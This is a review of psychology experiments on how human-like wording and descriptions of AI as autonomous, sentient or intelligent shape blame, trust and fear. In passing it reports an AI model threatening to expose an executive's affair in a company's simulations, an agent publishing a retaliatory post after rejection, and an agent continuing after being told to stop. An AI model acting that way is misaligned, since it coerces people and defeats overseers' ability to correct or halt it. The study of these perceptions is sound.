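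| Human-like version | Plainer version |
|---|---|
| New models "spend more time thinking before they respond" | New models "undergo a more in-depth computational process before generating outputs" |
| Models suddenly "have an epiphany, as if a lightbulb had switched on" | "the model's accuracy would be consistently low before all of a sudden improving" |
| Recommender systems "learn to understand the preferences" of people | Recommendation systems "undergo a training process to produce predictions of the preferences" of people |

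The fifth group, of 97 people, read openly alarming articles: an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Hinton's warnings, and a report from the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The researchers included this group to check that reading a few articles could change people's answers at all.

The two versions of the language-model articles did not always contain the same facts. In the human-like version, a researcher's team is working out how to stop "a hypothetical superintelligence from going rogue". In the plainer version, the team studies how to get "predictable and reliable outcomes from very advanced AI models", so readers never learn that anyone worries about a rogue superintelligence. If anything, this difference should have made it easier to find that human-like wording increases fear of losing control.

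The surveys measured thirteen outcomes. Participants read short scenarios and ranked the user, the developer and the AI system from most to least responsible. In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies and the customer has a life-threatening reaction. Participants also answered questions about whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it would match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how far testing can make it safe, and whether its effect on society is good or bad.

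### Separating the wording from everything else

People read about language models in either human-like or plainer wording, and rated AI's effect on society before and after reading, on a five-point scale where higher is more positive. The estimated effect of the wording was zero. The average rating rose by 0.13 in both groups, from 2.20 to 2.33 with the human-like version and from 1.84 to 1.97 with the plainer one. The groups differed by 0.36 after reading, but they had differed by the same amount before, so the gap is not evidence that human-like wording made readers more favourable to AI.

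This is a difference-in-differences estimate, the change in one group minus the change in the other:

effect of wording = (after − before) for human-like readers − (after − before) for plain readers

Comparing how much two groups' answers changed between the surveys removes any gap that existed before the reading. It also removes anything in the second survey that affected both groups equally. This matters for the questions about losing control, because the second survey used different statements from the first. One new statement was that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI systems. Agreement fell in all five groups, even among people who had just read the alarming articles, probably because the new statements were harder to agree with.

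To pool the two technologies, the researchers averaged the changes before comparing the wordings. Agreement on loss of control fell by an average of 0.52 points among readers of the two human-like versions (0.29 and 0.75) and 0.55 among readers of the plainer ones (0.41 and 0.69). Human-like wording therefore left people 0.03 points more worried about losing control than plainer wording did.

### How to read a Bayes factor

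A result close to zero may mean that the wording has no effect, or that the experiment was too imprecise to detect one. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the wording had no effect, so it does not distinguish between these two explanations. For the societal-impact question among language-model readers, the p-value was 0.93, but an experiment with very few participants can also produce a high p-value.

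The researchers therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = p(data | no effect) / p(data | some effect)

For the same question BF₀₁ was 6.64, so the answers were 6.64 times as probable if the wording had no effect as if it had one. The probability that there is no effect also depends on what someone believed beforehand. A reader who had thought an effect twice as likely as no effect should now think no effect about 3.3 times as likely as an effect. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, one above 10 is strong evidence, and one between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive. BF₁₀ is the inverse of BF₀₁, so a high value favours an effect.

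"Some effect" is too vague to predict anything, so the researchers had to specify how large the effect might be. They used a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one-eighth of the scale's width, or half a point on a five-point scale. Small effects are the most likely under this curve, but effects of half a point or more are quite possible.

### What moved readers and what did not

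| Outcome | Human-like against plainer wording, both technologies | Before and after the alarming articles |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the AI system | 7.3 for no effect | 2.2 for no change |
| Responsibility of the developer | 6.4 for no effect | 3.3 for no change |
| Responsibility of the user | 6.7 for no effect | 4.8 for no change |
| Loss of human control | 7.1 for no effect | 1.5 for no change |
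| Job replacement, all questions combined | 9.2 for no effect | 7.0 for no change |
| AI as good as human teachers | 1.8 for no effect | 1.8 for no change |
| What safety testing can achieve | 8.0 for no effect | 37 for a change |
| AI's impact on society | 8.2 for no effect | 147,324 for a change |

When the researchers pooled both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on twelve of the thirteen outcomes. It was inconclusive on the other, which was whether AI systems will be as good as human teachers. When they analysed each technology separately, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes for language models and ten for recommendation systems, and was inconclusive on the rest. They also tested whether the effect of wording differed between the two technologies. The evidence favoured no difference on four outcomes and was inconclusive on nine.

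These results count against both predictions. Readers of the human-like articles were no more likely to say that AI will replace experts, and they did not move the AI system up or the developer down when ranking who is responsible. People who read the alarming articles, however, rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower than before, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. Both ratings rose slightly in the other four groups.

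Participants also used more human-like phrases after reading the alarming articles. Before and after reading, they described a conversation between a person and a chatbot in a few sentences, and a language model counted the human-like phrases. The Bayes factor in favour of a change was 2,671, but participants described a different conversation each time, so the second one may account for part of the increase. Among articles about language models, those with human-like wording led to no more of these phrases than plainer ones did (BF₀₁ = 18). The results were inconclusive for articles about recommendation systems and for both technologies pooled.

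The researchers suggest that readers may respond more to the content of a text than to its style. The results from the group that read alarming articles aren't enough to establish this, because those articles differed from the others in both content and style. The Anthropic report describes a model that threatens someone, so its content is frightening and its description of the model is human-like. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give another group the same report in plainer words.

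### How small an effect could have gone unnoticed

The Bayes factors look more decisive than they are. Their size depends on the rival hypothesis, which in this experiment predicted large effects. With a standard deviation of half a point, it implied a 42% chance that wording alone would shift opinion by more than 0.40 points, the shift in views of AI's social impact that followed the alarming articles. Few critics of human-like wording would claim that replacing "thinks" with "processes" changes opinion more than a report about blackmail does. Against a rival hypothesis that predicts such large effects, the Bayes factor can strongly favor "no effect" even if a small effect exists.

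The researchers checked this by repeating the analysis with narrower and wider curves. They describe the results as generally consistent, and no outcome favoured an effect under any curve. But the evidence for no effect was much weaker with a curve half as wide as the original. The number of comparisons favouring no effect fell from 17 of 26 (thirteen outcomes for each technology) to five, and nearly all the others were inconclusive about a smaller effect.

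For loss of control, the published figures imply that the 0.03-point difference has a margin of error of a little over 0.1 points either way. A true shift of 0.25 points is therefore very unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed one of 0.05. To detect an effect that small reliably, researchers would need about 8,000 readers, and this comparison had 718.

### Which product would you trust?

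Bender and Inie had tested part of the case for their advice two years before they published it. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people pitches for eight pairs of invented products, such as AI tutors, drones and tools for diagnosing illness online. Only one pitch in each pair, chosen at random, used human-like wording. Participants answered one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more for their own use, and which they thought would give its users better output.

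If wording made no difference, people would choose the human-like pitch about half the time. They chose it in 2,544 of 4,985 decisions about their own use and in 2,529 of 4,968 about other users. Both are 51%, which is not reliably different from half.

Some applications were exceptions. Across the two studies combined, people trusted the human-like versions of recommender systems and personal assistants more for their own use, and the preference went in the same direction in each study. For drones, people in the first study preferred the plainer pitches, but this preference disappeared in the second study, which used a different kind of human-like wording for drones. With so many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance, so the preferences that appeared in both studies deserve more weight than the one for drones.

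Age was the only personal characteristic associated with a preference. People aged 61 to 65 preferred human-like wording and people over 65 preferred plainer wording, but these groups had 26 and 37 members, and Inie and colleagues declined to generalise from them.

Some participants' comments point to a problem with the proposal to change the vocabulary. One of the assistants, Cameron, was described as running on "artificial intelligence" in one version and on "automatic pattern matching" in the other. A participant who saw the second version wrote that they would trust it with personal data "more than any AI". Another preferred a legal product because "this one doesn't use neural networks", although the plainer description had only renamed them "weighted networks". These readers trusted a system more because the technical wording hid what it was. Inie and colleagues consider this a significant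 risk. Nobody knows how common the mistake is, because comments were optional and only a few people made it.

The experiment also forced people to choose between two products. Many wrote that they distrusted both and had picked the one that could do less damage. This design can show which product people prefer, but not whether the wording made them less wary of both.

### One label for a car

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, the philosophers Dorsch and Deroy (2025) tested the effect of changing only this label. Manufacturers and legislators often speak of "trustworthy AI". Some philosophers object that trust presupposes goodwill or moral sensitivity, which machines lack, and prefer to call a machine that works as expected "reliable".

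Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people a short definition of either "trustworthy" or "reliable", followed by three scenarios in which AI helps a driver to plan, park or steer. Contrary to their prediction, the "trustworthy" label did not lead people to hold the AI less accountable or blame it less. The average blame rating was 3.50 out of 5 with "trustworthy" and 3.52 with "reliable". The label also made no detectable difference to how confident people felt about driving with the system or learning to drive with it.

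Two of eight more general questions did show a difference. People in the "trustworthy" group agreed more that AI in cars would be easy to learn to use, and that it cares about our well-being. The first result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and with eight questions one result like this could easily be chance. The second is stronger (p = 0.003), but that group had just read that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", and Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge that participants may have been repeating this definition. Even if they believed it, the belief did not make them more willing to use the technology.

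### Blaming "Dr. AI"

Earlier research gave Petersen and Almor good reason to expect that grammar would affect blame. Their 2025 paper, *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, cites an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky about a restaurant customer, Mrs. Smith, who reaches for a napkin. Some people read that "she toppled the candle" and others that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed her more and held her liable for more of the damage. Another team has since replicated the result. Other researchers found that people held radon gas more responsible for harm when it was the subject of an active verb.

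Petersen and Almor wrote two accounts of a chatbot, "Dr. A.I.", whose advice puts several people in hospital and kills one. In the agent version, the chatbot "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". The instrument version names the company first, and the chatbot merely generates the recommendation. As in the larger experiment, the two versions also differ slightly in their facts. The agent version bases the advice on what the chatbot "knew" about its users, and the instrument version bases it on "the company's data". Each of 122 students read one account, then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

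The average blame ratings barely differed between the two versions. The AI's rating was 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version. The company's was 72.1 and 69.3, so students blamed the company slightly more when the chatbot was presented as the agent. Critics of human-like wording would expect the opposite. Petersen and Almor warn that these averages aren't very informative, because many answers were exactly 0, 50 or 100.

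Petersen and Almor found effects only in statistical models that accounted for students' self-reported experience with AI. In these models, students with little experience blamed the AI more when it was the agent (p = 0.032), while more experienced students did not. They also report that the agent version reduced blame for the company, and more so among experienced students. They conclude that such wording can lead even experienced people to blame companies less.

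The second conclusion goes further than the data. When a model lets the effect of wording vary with experience, its main estimate for the effect of wording applies only to people at one level of experience. That estimate therefore doesn't show that everyone blamed the company less, and the averages don't suggest it either. The experienced students were not experts, and half the sample rated their experience at 10 out of 100 or lower. Petersen and Almor also chose each model after comparing several, which makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance. The effect of experience is worth testing again, and it has some support from research on robots. In one study Petersen and Almor cite, factory workers saw a robot as more human-like when the text called it Paul and said that it "waits patiently" during lunch. A later study with technology students did not find this.

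This small experiment still has an advantage over the one with 815 people, because participants judged the system they had just read about. In the larger one, participants read about language models in general and then ranked who was to blame when an unrelated restaurant's chatbot gave bad advice. Wording might affect how people judge the system it describes without affecting how they judge a different one. In disputes over a real incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, people are judging the system described.

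### Beyond a single sitting

None of these experiments measured the effect of reading human-like descriptions of AI for years. *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found such descriptions in 74% of a year's research abstracts from a leading conference on language technology, and in 88% of news articles from the same period. A participant who reads eight plainly worded pages has probably already read hundreds that describe AI in human-like terms. The experiments therefore test whether a little more of this wording, or a short break from it, changes people's views. Bender and Inie want writers to give it up altogether, but a single sitting would not reveal any harm that comes from repetition. Researchers could vary what people read about AI over several months and see whether their views diverge.

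Small effects can also matter when the audience is large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human-like headlines led one reader in a hundred to blame the software instead of the company. An experiment of this size would probably be too small to detect that effect, but among 50 million readers, half a million would shift their blame. Small effects in the other direction also add up, such as when plainer wording leads a few people to think a product contains no AI.

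Some readers may think of AI in human terms whatever the text says. Most of the 815 participants had used a chatbot, and *From tools to thieves* (2025), which collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans, suggests that people already have many comparisons of their own. Someone who pictures a chatbot as a person may read "the model outputs an answer" and still imagine it speaking. Both versions would then leave that reader with much the same belief, and the experiment would show no effect of wording even if the human comparison strongly influenced what they thought. To detect this influence, researchers would need to measure how people think about AI before they read anything and check whether the plainer version changed it.

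The questions participants were asked also matter. In experiments that described crime as a beast or a virus, people judged the crime problem they had just read about. Most of the AI experiments asked about general attitudes, trust in an invented product, or blame for harm that had already happened. None of the AI experiments told one group that an agent had "retaliated" and another group that it had published a critical post after a rejection, and then asked both groups what the agent was likely to do next.

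## Experiments that describe an AI as autonomous, feeling or highly intelligent

Telling people that an AI can start work on its own gives them a new fact, while writing "thinks" instead of "processes" mostly does not. If the new fact makes them more afraid, their fear may be justified, since a machine that can switch itself on is harder to control. A change in judgement is therefore less reason to suspect a reasoning error in these experiments than in the ones that changed only the wording, most of which found little or no effect.

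People are more likely to make a mistake at the next step, when they infer a trait that the description didn't mention. For example, someone may read that a system feels pleasure and conclude that it also makes its own decisions, or read that it is brilliant and conclude that it means well. These inferences rely on an analogy to people, in whom these traits seem to go together.

### An assistant called Corion

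Pauketat and colleagues studied two such traits, autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself) and sentience (the capacity to sense and feel). They ran three pilot studies with 374 US adults to learn what people mean by these words and to test their own descriptions. Participants associated autonomy with independence, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, awareness and consciousness. They also associated sentience with human-like intelligence and being alive. The two concepts overlapped even before participants had read about a particular AI, since they counted free will as part of both.

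The four main experiments had 2,702 participants, also from the US, who read about an invented "smart artificial assistant" called Corion that does calculations and looks up information. Each description consisted of seven statements and a story about a cool breeze. The autonomous Corion switches itself on when the breeze cools the room, abandons its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat. The non-autonomous Corion stays off until someone needs a calculation. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze, and the non-sentient one feels nothing. Experiment 1 varied only autonomy and experiment 2 only sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 varied both, so participants read about an assistant with both traits, one or neither.

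In every version, Corion then has a bad day at work. The boss blames it for a mistake and makes it work overtime while its colleagues get to stop. The text calls Corion "they" throughout. So even the group that read about an assistant with neither trait read about something like an office worker. The experiments therefore show the effect of adding autonomy or feeling to a character that already seems fairly human.

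Participants rated Corion's mind on a scale from 0 to 100. On seven-point scales, they also answered questions about AI in general, such as whether AIs may harm future generations, whether they deserve respect, and whether governments should ban some advanced forms of AI. To compare answers on different scales, researchers use an effect size called Cohen's d:

d = (average with the trait − average without it) / standard deviation of the answers

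The table gives d for each experiment. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The values for experiments 3 and 4 were converted from the published test statistics. "None" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Autonomy (experiments 1, 3, 4) | Sentience (experiments 2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Corion's mind | 1.47, 0.82, 0.71 | 2.14, 2.49, 1.97 |
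| Corion's other trait | 1.30, 0.26, 0.24 | 1.64, 0.45, 0.43 |
| Moral treatment of AIs | 0.44, 0.22, 0.24 | 0.24 (p = 0.054), 0.41, 0.28 |
| Threat from AIs | 0.28, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.32, none, none |
| Support for bans | none, none, none | 0.30, −0.15, none |

Both traits greatly changed people's view of Corion's mind but only slightly changed their view of the threat from AI. In experiment 1, describing Corion as autonomous raised the mind rating by about 28 points out of 100 and perceived threat by half a point out of seven.

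### From feeling to acting

In experiment 1, which did not mention whether Corion could feel anything, participants who read that it was autonomous rated its capacity to feel about 30 points higher than the others did. In experiment 2, which did not mention autonomy, reading that Corion had feelings raised its autonomy rating by 37 points. These participants had no information about the trait they were rating, so it was natural to judge from people and animals, which have both traits.

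In experiments 3 and 4, the description covered both traits, so participants no longer had to guess. The inference became much weaker but did not disappear. Participants who had read that Corion "does not act independently from others in the world" rated it somewhat more autonomous if they had also read that it enjoyed the breeze. This looks like a tacit analogy that persists despite an explicit statement to the contrary. But Pauketat and colleagues point out that an AI that feels but cannot act for itself is hard to imagine, so some participants may not have believed the description.

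The same inference may explain why sentience seemed threatening in experiment 2 but not afterwards. If people fear a feeling machine mainly because they assume it will act on its feelings, the fear should fade once they learn whether it can act. Exploratory analyses of experiment 4 support this explanation. However, experiment 3 took place after the release of ChatGPT, and public attitudes may have changed since experiment 2. A better test would randomly assign which participants within one experiment learn about Corion's autonomy.

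Autonomy raised perceived threat in all three experiments that varied it, though the effect was very small in experiment 4. It is reasonable to be warier of an assistant that picks its own goals, but the questions were about robots and AIs in general. A story about Corion, a fictional assistant, is not evidence that real AI systems will harm future generations. Participants may have been generalising from this single case, or they may have answered with Corion in mind or taken the story as a hint about where the technology is going.

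Describing Corion as autonomous did not detectably increase support for bans, even though people who saw more threat also tended to favour bans (the correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.58). This is weaker evidence than it seems that people can become more afraid of AI without becoming more supportive of bans. Even if the correlation existed only because fear causes support, a rise of 0.28 in perceived threat would raise support for bans by only about 0.14. The estimated increase in experiment 1 was 0.12, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 254 people. The questions about bans also matched the story poorly, since one was about AI-enhanced humans and another about sentient AI. Somebody alarmed by an assistant that switches itself on might not see how either ban would help.

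### Do people expect a smarter AI to be more moral?

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested whether people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. In Pilot A, 331 British adults read one of two accounts of what experts expect. In the first, AI would probably become far more intelligent than any human. In the second, it could never be smart in the way humans are, and chatbots only repeat words back to people. Those who read the first account expected AI to be more moral (an average of 3.20 versus 2.57 on a seven-point scale) and more trustworthy, but also more dangerous (5.08 versus 4.05).

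Pilot B described a specific system, OmegaAI, which either found a promising vaccine within minutes or produced biological nonsense. Participants again rated the successful version as more moral. They rated it as slightly less dangerous, but the Bayes factor was 1.0, which favours neither an effect nor its absence. Myers and Everett acknowledge that this story mixes intelligence with doing good. An AI that helps to cure a disease may seem moral because of what it did rather than because it is clever.

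The later studies therefore described intelligence in general terms. Some compared two groups, while in others the same people rated OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough made it much more intelligent. The table shows the average ratings for the less and more intelligent AI. Studies 2a and 2b replaced the general question about morality with more specific ones, and the table gives their results for moral motivation.

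| Study | Less intelligent and more intelligent AI | Morality | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Never as smart as people; smarter than any person | 2.57, 3.20 | 4.05, 5.08 |
| Pilot B | Fails at vaccine research; succeeds | 2.72, 3.65 | 4.39, 4.07 |
| Pilot C | Similar to ChatGPT; superintelligent | 3.22, 3.46 | 4.06, 4.89 |
| Pilot D | No better than current models; nearing superintelligence | 2.68, 3.12 | 3.92, 4.81 |
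| Study 1a | Very low intelligence; extremely high | 2.55, 3.49 | 4.38, 4.39 |
| Study 1b | Very low; superhuman | 2.43, 3.54 | 4.49, 4.51 |
| Study 2a | Very bad at reaching its goals; very good | 2.77, 4.03 | 4.60, 4.49 |
| Study 2b | Very bad at reaching its goals; very good | 2.76, 4.51 | 4.68, 4.31 |

In Myers and Everett's experiments, participants rated the more intelligent AI as more moral than the less intelligent one every time. But when asked to compare it with an average person, participants in the four pilots and in Studies 1a and 1b still rated it as less moral. Trust usually rose with intelligence too, though it fell slightly in Pilot C.

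The danger ratings are harder to explain. They rose by 0.8 to 1.0 points in three of the pilots but stayed level or fell slightly elsewhere. Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence has opposing effects, because it makes an AI more capable of harm but also makes it seem kinder. The difference may also depend on the AI that participants started with. Those in Pilots C and D started with one similar to the chatbots they knew and rated its danger at about 4, while those in Studies 1a to 2b read about an AI of very low intelligence and rated it 4.4 to 4.7. People may fear an unintelligent AI for its mistakes and a highly intelligent one for its power, so the two might receive similar ratings.

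This explanation doesn't fit all the results either, because how dangerous a smarter AI seems evidently depends on how researchers ask. Study 3 also began with a very unintelligent AI, but participants directly rated how the breakthrough would change the danger, on a scale from −50 to 50. The average answer was an increase of 13. When people only rated the danger before and after, as in Study 1b, the same kind of breakthrough made no difference.

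### Understanding morality and caring about it

A moral person both knows what is right and wants to do it. Greater intelligence could well help an AI know what is right, since a more capable system should be better at learning what people approve of and predicting what will hurt them. But an AI could have this knowledge without wanting to act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, expect a dangerous AI to know exactly what people meant and not to care.

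Studies 2a, 2b and 3 therefore asked about moral competence and moral motivation separately. The competence questions covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. The motivation questions covered concern to avoid harm, motivation to help others, and fairness. The researchers also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent has, so an AI that gets better at stealing money would count as more intelligent.

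Participants expected a more intelligent AI to have both greater moral competence and greater moral motivation. In Study 2b, making OmegaAI more intelligent raised its rating for moral competence from 2.22 to 4.73 and its rating for moral motivation from 2.76 to 4.51. Study 3 asked participants directly what would change as a result of the breakthrough, and they expected competence to rise by 19 points and motivation by 14. They were therefore attributing the increases to the breakthrough, rather than giving two separate ratings that happened to rise together.

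The motivation score may still partly reflect perceived competence. For the fairness question, for instance, participants judged whether OmegaAI was "unbiased and impartial", and someone might say yes because they think of computers as impartial calculators. That would be mechanomorphism rather than a belief that the machine cares about anyone. Participants might likewise take "motivated to help others" to mean that the product is designed to help. Separate results for each question would show how much of the increase came from participants expecting OmegaAI to care about people.

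Participants seemed to understand why motivation matters. In Study 3, those who expected a larger rise in moral motivation also expected a larger rise in trustworthiness and a smaller rise in danger. Among people who expected the same change in motivation, those who expected a larger gain in moral competence trusted the agent slightly less. These are correlations between answers, so they don't show what caused the trust. But they make sense, because an agent that understands people better without caring about them more could be better at manipulating them.

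### Is the inference a mistake?

Myers and Everett judge this inference against the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Bostrom (2012) stated the thesis, with some caveats, in *The Superintelligent Will*. Stuart Armstrong defends it in *Arguing Orthogonality, published form*, and writes of "final goals" rather than "ethics" because he thinks "ethics" already makes readers picture a person. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares the thesis to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, so knowing how the world works does not by itself tell anyone what to want.

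The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. It would still be true if every intelligent AI turned out to be kind, as long as something other than intelligence had made them kind. So a participant can guess that a smarter AI will probably be more moral without contradicting the thesis. Whether that guess is reasonable depends on what connects intelligence and morality in people, and whether the AI has the same connection.

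*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's later book, attributes the expectation to our tendency to credit intelligent humans with wisdom and benevolence. That tendency may have some basis. People depend on one another, so a clever person can see that cheating everyone is a bad plan, and a person who already cares about others can use intelligence to help them more effectively. But both explanations assume someone who needs other people or cares about them. Even in humans, intelligence and benevolence are only loosely connected. Some psychopaths are highly intelligent and understand moral norms well without feeling bound by them, and Armstrong thinks that high intelligence does not greatly affect people's ethics. In an AI that neither needed anyone's cooperation nor cared about anyone to begin with, there would be no such connection.

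One can also argue that intelligence leads to morality without comparing AI to people. Some philosophers hold that moral truths can be discovered, and that any rational agent who recognises them will be motivated to act on them. If both claims are true, greater intelligence should tend to improve the motives of any mind, including an artificial one. Armstrong replied by asking how well a chess computer would have to play before it started feeding the hungry. The idea does sound odd for such a narrow program, though a defender could say that a chess computer never thinks about morality. Myers and Everett do not claim to settle this dispute, and nobody asked the participants for their views on it.

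For the AI systems that companies actually build, training might provide the connection. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations with human preferences in moral dilemmas. Larger models matched people more closely, following roughly

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where D is the distance from human preferences and S is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. With ten times as many parameters, the distance shrinks by about a fifth. The curve explains half of the variation between models, so size leaves much unexplained.

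Other measurements gave different results. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models a questionnaire about which kinds of moral concern matter to them, and found that more capable models differed more from a representative sample of people. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) tested whether models that process images as well as text keep their moral judgements under pressure. Larger models were not reliably better at this, and in one family the larger ones changed their answers more easily when a user rejected them. The three studies can all be right, because they measure different things, namely agreement on dilemmas, the weight given to different values, and resistance to pressure. None measures whether a model would act on its stated judgement when that conflicted with a goal.

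Myers and Everett attribute the agreement between capable models and people largely to deliberate safety training, such as rewarding models for answers that people approve of. If they are right, someone who expects a smarter AI to be better behaved will often be correct about today's commercial products, but mainly because of the training rather than the intelligence. That person would be wrong about an equally capable model whose developer had skipped the training or whose user had removed it. The expectation could also lead to worse-behaved models, since people who think that intelligence brings morality may see less need to pay for the training.

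The ratings do not show why people made the inference. Some may have assumed that whoever built a more intelligent AI would also have taken care to make it safe. The researchers tried to exclude this by attributing the change to a breakthrough in intelligence alone, but participants may still have assumed it. Others may have interpreted the scale differently, because its lowest point, "not at all" moral, could describe either a cruel person or an object with no moral qualities. The rise from 2.4 to 3.5 might therefore mean that participants thought OmegaAI had gained some moral qualities, rather than that it had become less bad.

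Myers and Everett doubt that anthropomorphism fully explains why participants rated a more intelligent AI as more moral. Along with OmegaAI, the main studies described a man called Tom, whose intelligence was very low or very high, or rose dramatically after he took a pill. If participants were simply applying their beliefs about people to machines, intelligence should raise the AI's morality ratings no more than Tom's. The effects were similar in Studies 1a and 2a, but in Study 1b the AI's rating rose by 1.1 points and Tom's by only 0.2.

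A human analogy could still produce this result if intelligence makes an AI seem more like a person. In Study 2b, participants rated Tom's moral motivation at 3.94 before the pill made him highly intelligent and 4.78 after it. OmegaAI's rating rose from 2.76 to 4.51 when it became highly intelligent, which narrowed the gap between them from 1.18 to 0.27. Participants may have thought of the unintelligent OmegaAI as a faulty appliance and the highly intelligent one as a sort of person, and so expected ordinary human decency from it. The studies didn't measure how human-like OmegaAI seemed, so they can't test this explanation. Myers and Everett suggest repeating them with intelligent aliens, which would help to show whether people expect decency from any intelligent mind or mainly from one that reminds them of humans.

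Tom seemed more dangerous when he was described as more intelligent in all five main studies, although the difference in Study 1a could easily be due to chance. These results, taken from the article's own tables, contradict its claim in places that intelligence made humans seem less dangerous.

### Who feels in charge

Human-likeness can also affect judgements of risk when it adds no relevant information. In *Gaming with Mr. Slot or Gaming the Slot Machine?* (2011), Kim and McGill asked 61 students to write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. In what seemed to be a separate study, the students then looked at a picture of a slot machine and read how the game worked. The machine had three red bars, which formed two eyes and a mouth in one version and joined into a plain strip in the other.

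The face made the game seem less risky to students who had been thinking about their own power (4.53 out of 7, against 5.02 without the face) and riskier to those who had been thinking about their powerlessness (5.41 against 4.81). Kim and McGill argue that people apply their social expectations to anything that seems human, so someone used to getting their way with other people expects to get their way with the machine too.

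A second experiment, with 84 students, replaced the slot machine with skin cancer. One leaflet compared cancers to a crime family whose members "don't care that you are just starting out in life", and the other used ordinary medical terms. Students who felt powerful saw less risk in the humanised version, as before (6.08 out of 9, against 7.00), while students who felt powerless saw more (7.45 against 6.59). The two groups also differed in how far they thought they could resist or fight off the disease, as the explanation predicts.

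A painted face or a crime metaphor doesn't change the odds, so these experiments come closer to testing framing than the ones about Corion or OmegaAI. But they were small, with about 15 to 20 students in each group, and several comparisons fell just short of statistical significance. They provide better evidence that the effect of human-likeness depends on power than of how large the effect is in either group.

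If the pattern is real, an experiment may find no overall effect because human-likeness pushes powerful and powerless people in opposite directions. Averaged over both groups of students, the slot machine's risk score was 4.97 with a face and 4.92 without one, and the averages for skin cancer were 6.77 and 6.80. A researcher who had not asked about power would have concluded that human-likeness made no difference. The experiments on descriptions of AI did not separate readers by power. An executive who decides how to use an AI system and a clerk whose job it may take could react very differently to the same human-like description, though nobody has tested this.

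Unlike a slot machine, a chatbot responds to instructions and persuasion, so someone who is good at directing people may really be better at directing it. The powerful students' sense of control over a slot machine was an illusion, but similar confidence with a chatbot would be misplaced only where that skill stops working, for example with an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop.

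Kim and McGill's third experiment tested the reverse effect, whether the way a machine treats people changes how human it seems to them. 79 students played a slot machine ten times, with the results secretly fixed so that half won seven games and half lost seven. They then saw a picture of the machine with a face and one without, and marked on a nine-point scale which looked more like the machine they had played. Students who felt powerful placed it nearer the face after winning than after losing (6.55 against 4.62). Students who felt powerless showed the opposite pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant. The scale measured how human the machine looked in memory, not whether students thought it had a mind. Still, the result suggests another explanation for surveys in which people who see AI as human-like also see it as more dangerous. Their fear may have made AI seem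 more human to them.

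## Whether people notice when a metaphor sways them

When people in Myers and Everett's experiments rated a more intelligent AI as more moral, some could probably have explained why. One might have said that clever people tend to be more considerate, so a clever machine should be too. Others may have relied on the same comparison without realising it, and would have given a different reason if asked.

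Whether people notice a comparison's influence matters for correcting their mistakes. Someone who doesn't notice it will defend the conclusion on other grounds, and refuting those grounds may not change their mind.

The AI experiments described so far were not designed to tell these two cases apart. The best-developed tests use metaphors that liken crime to an animal or a disease, so they are evidence about metaphor in general rather than about AI.

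### A beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a short report about rising crime in Addison, an invented city. One version called crime "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The other called it "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods. Both included the same figures, such as a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 in three years.

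The researchers had already asked 28 other people how to deal with a literal beast or virus. Everyone who imagined a beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined a virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading. If readers applied these ideas to crime, the beast metaphor should lead to more calls for police and prisons, and the virus metaphor to more calls for social reforms such as better schools.

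In the first experiment, 485 students wrote down what Addison should do, and two coders sorted the answers without knowing which version each student had read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the predicted difference, then ran four more experiments online. For experiments 1 to 3, the percentages are the share of proposals that favoured enforcement. For experiments 4 and 5, they are the share of people who chose to investigate the police or prisons, rather than schools or the economy, before advising the city.

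| Experiment | Where the metaphor appeared | Beast | Virus | Named the metaphor as most influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening sentence and a later verb | 74% | 56% | 3% |
| 2 | One word in the opening sentence | 71% | 54% | 7% |
| 3 | Nowhere; people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading | 64% | 65% | – |
| 4 | One word in the opening sentence | 40% | 22% | 15% |
| 5 | One word in the last sentence | 31% | 36% | 10% |

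In experiment 2, the two versions differed only in whether crime was "a beast" or "a virus" ravaging the city. Many people proposed more police, which could mean more arrests or more officers visiting schools. When the researchers sorted these answers by what each person said a police officer's role was, the gap between the versions widened to 59% versus 37%.

Experiment 3 tested whether the word "beast" has its effect merely by making people think of hunting and cages. Thinking of a synonym for "beast" did not change what people proposed, so the word apparently has to describe crime to have an effect.

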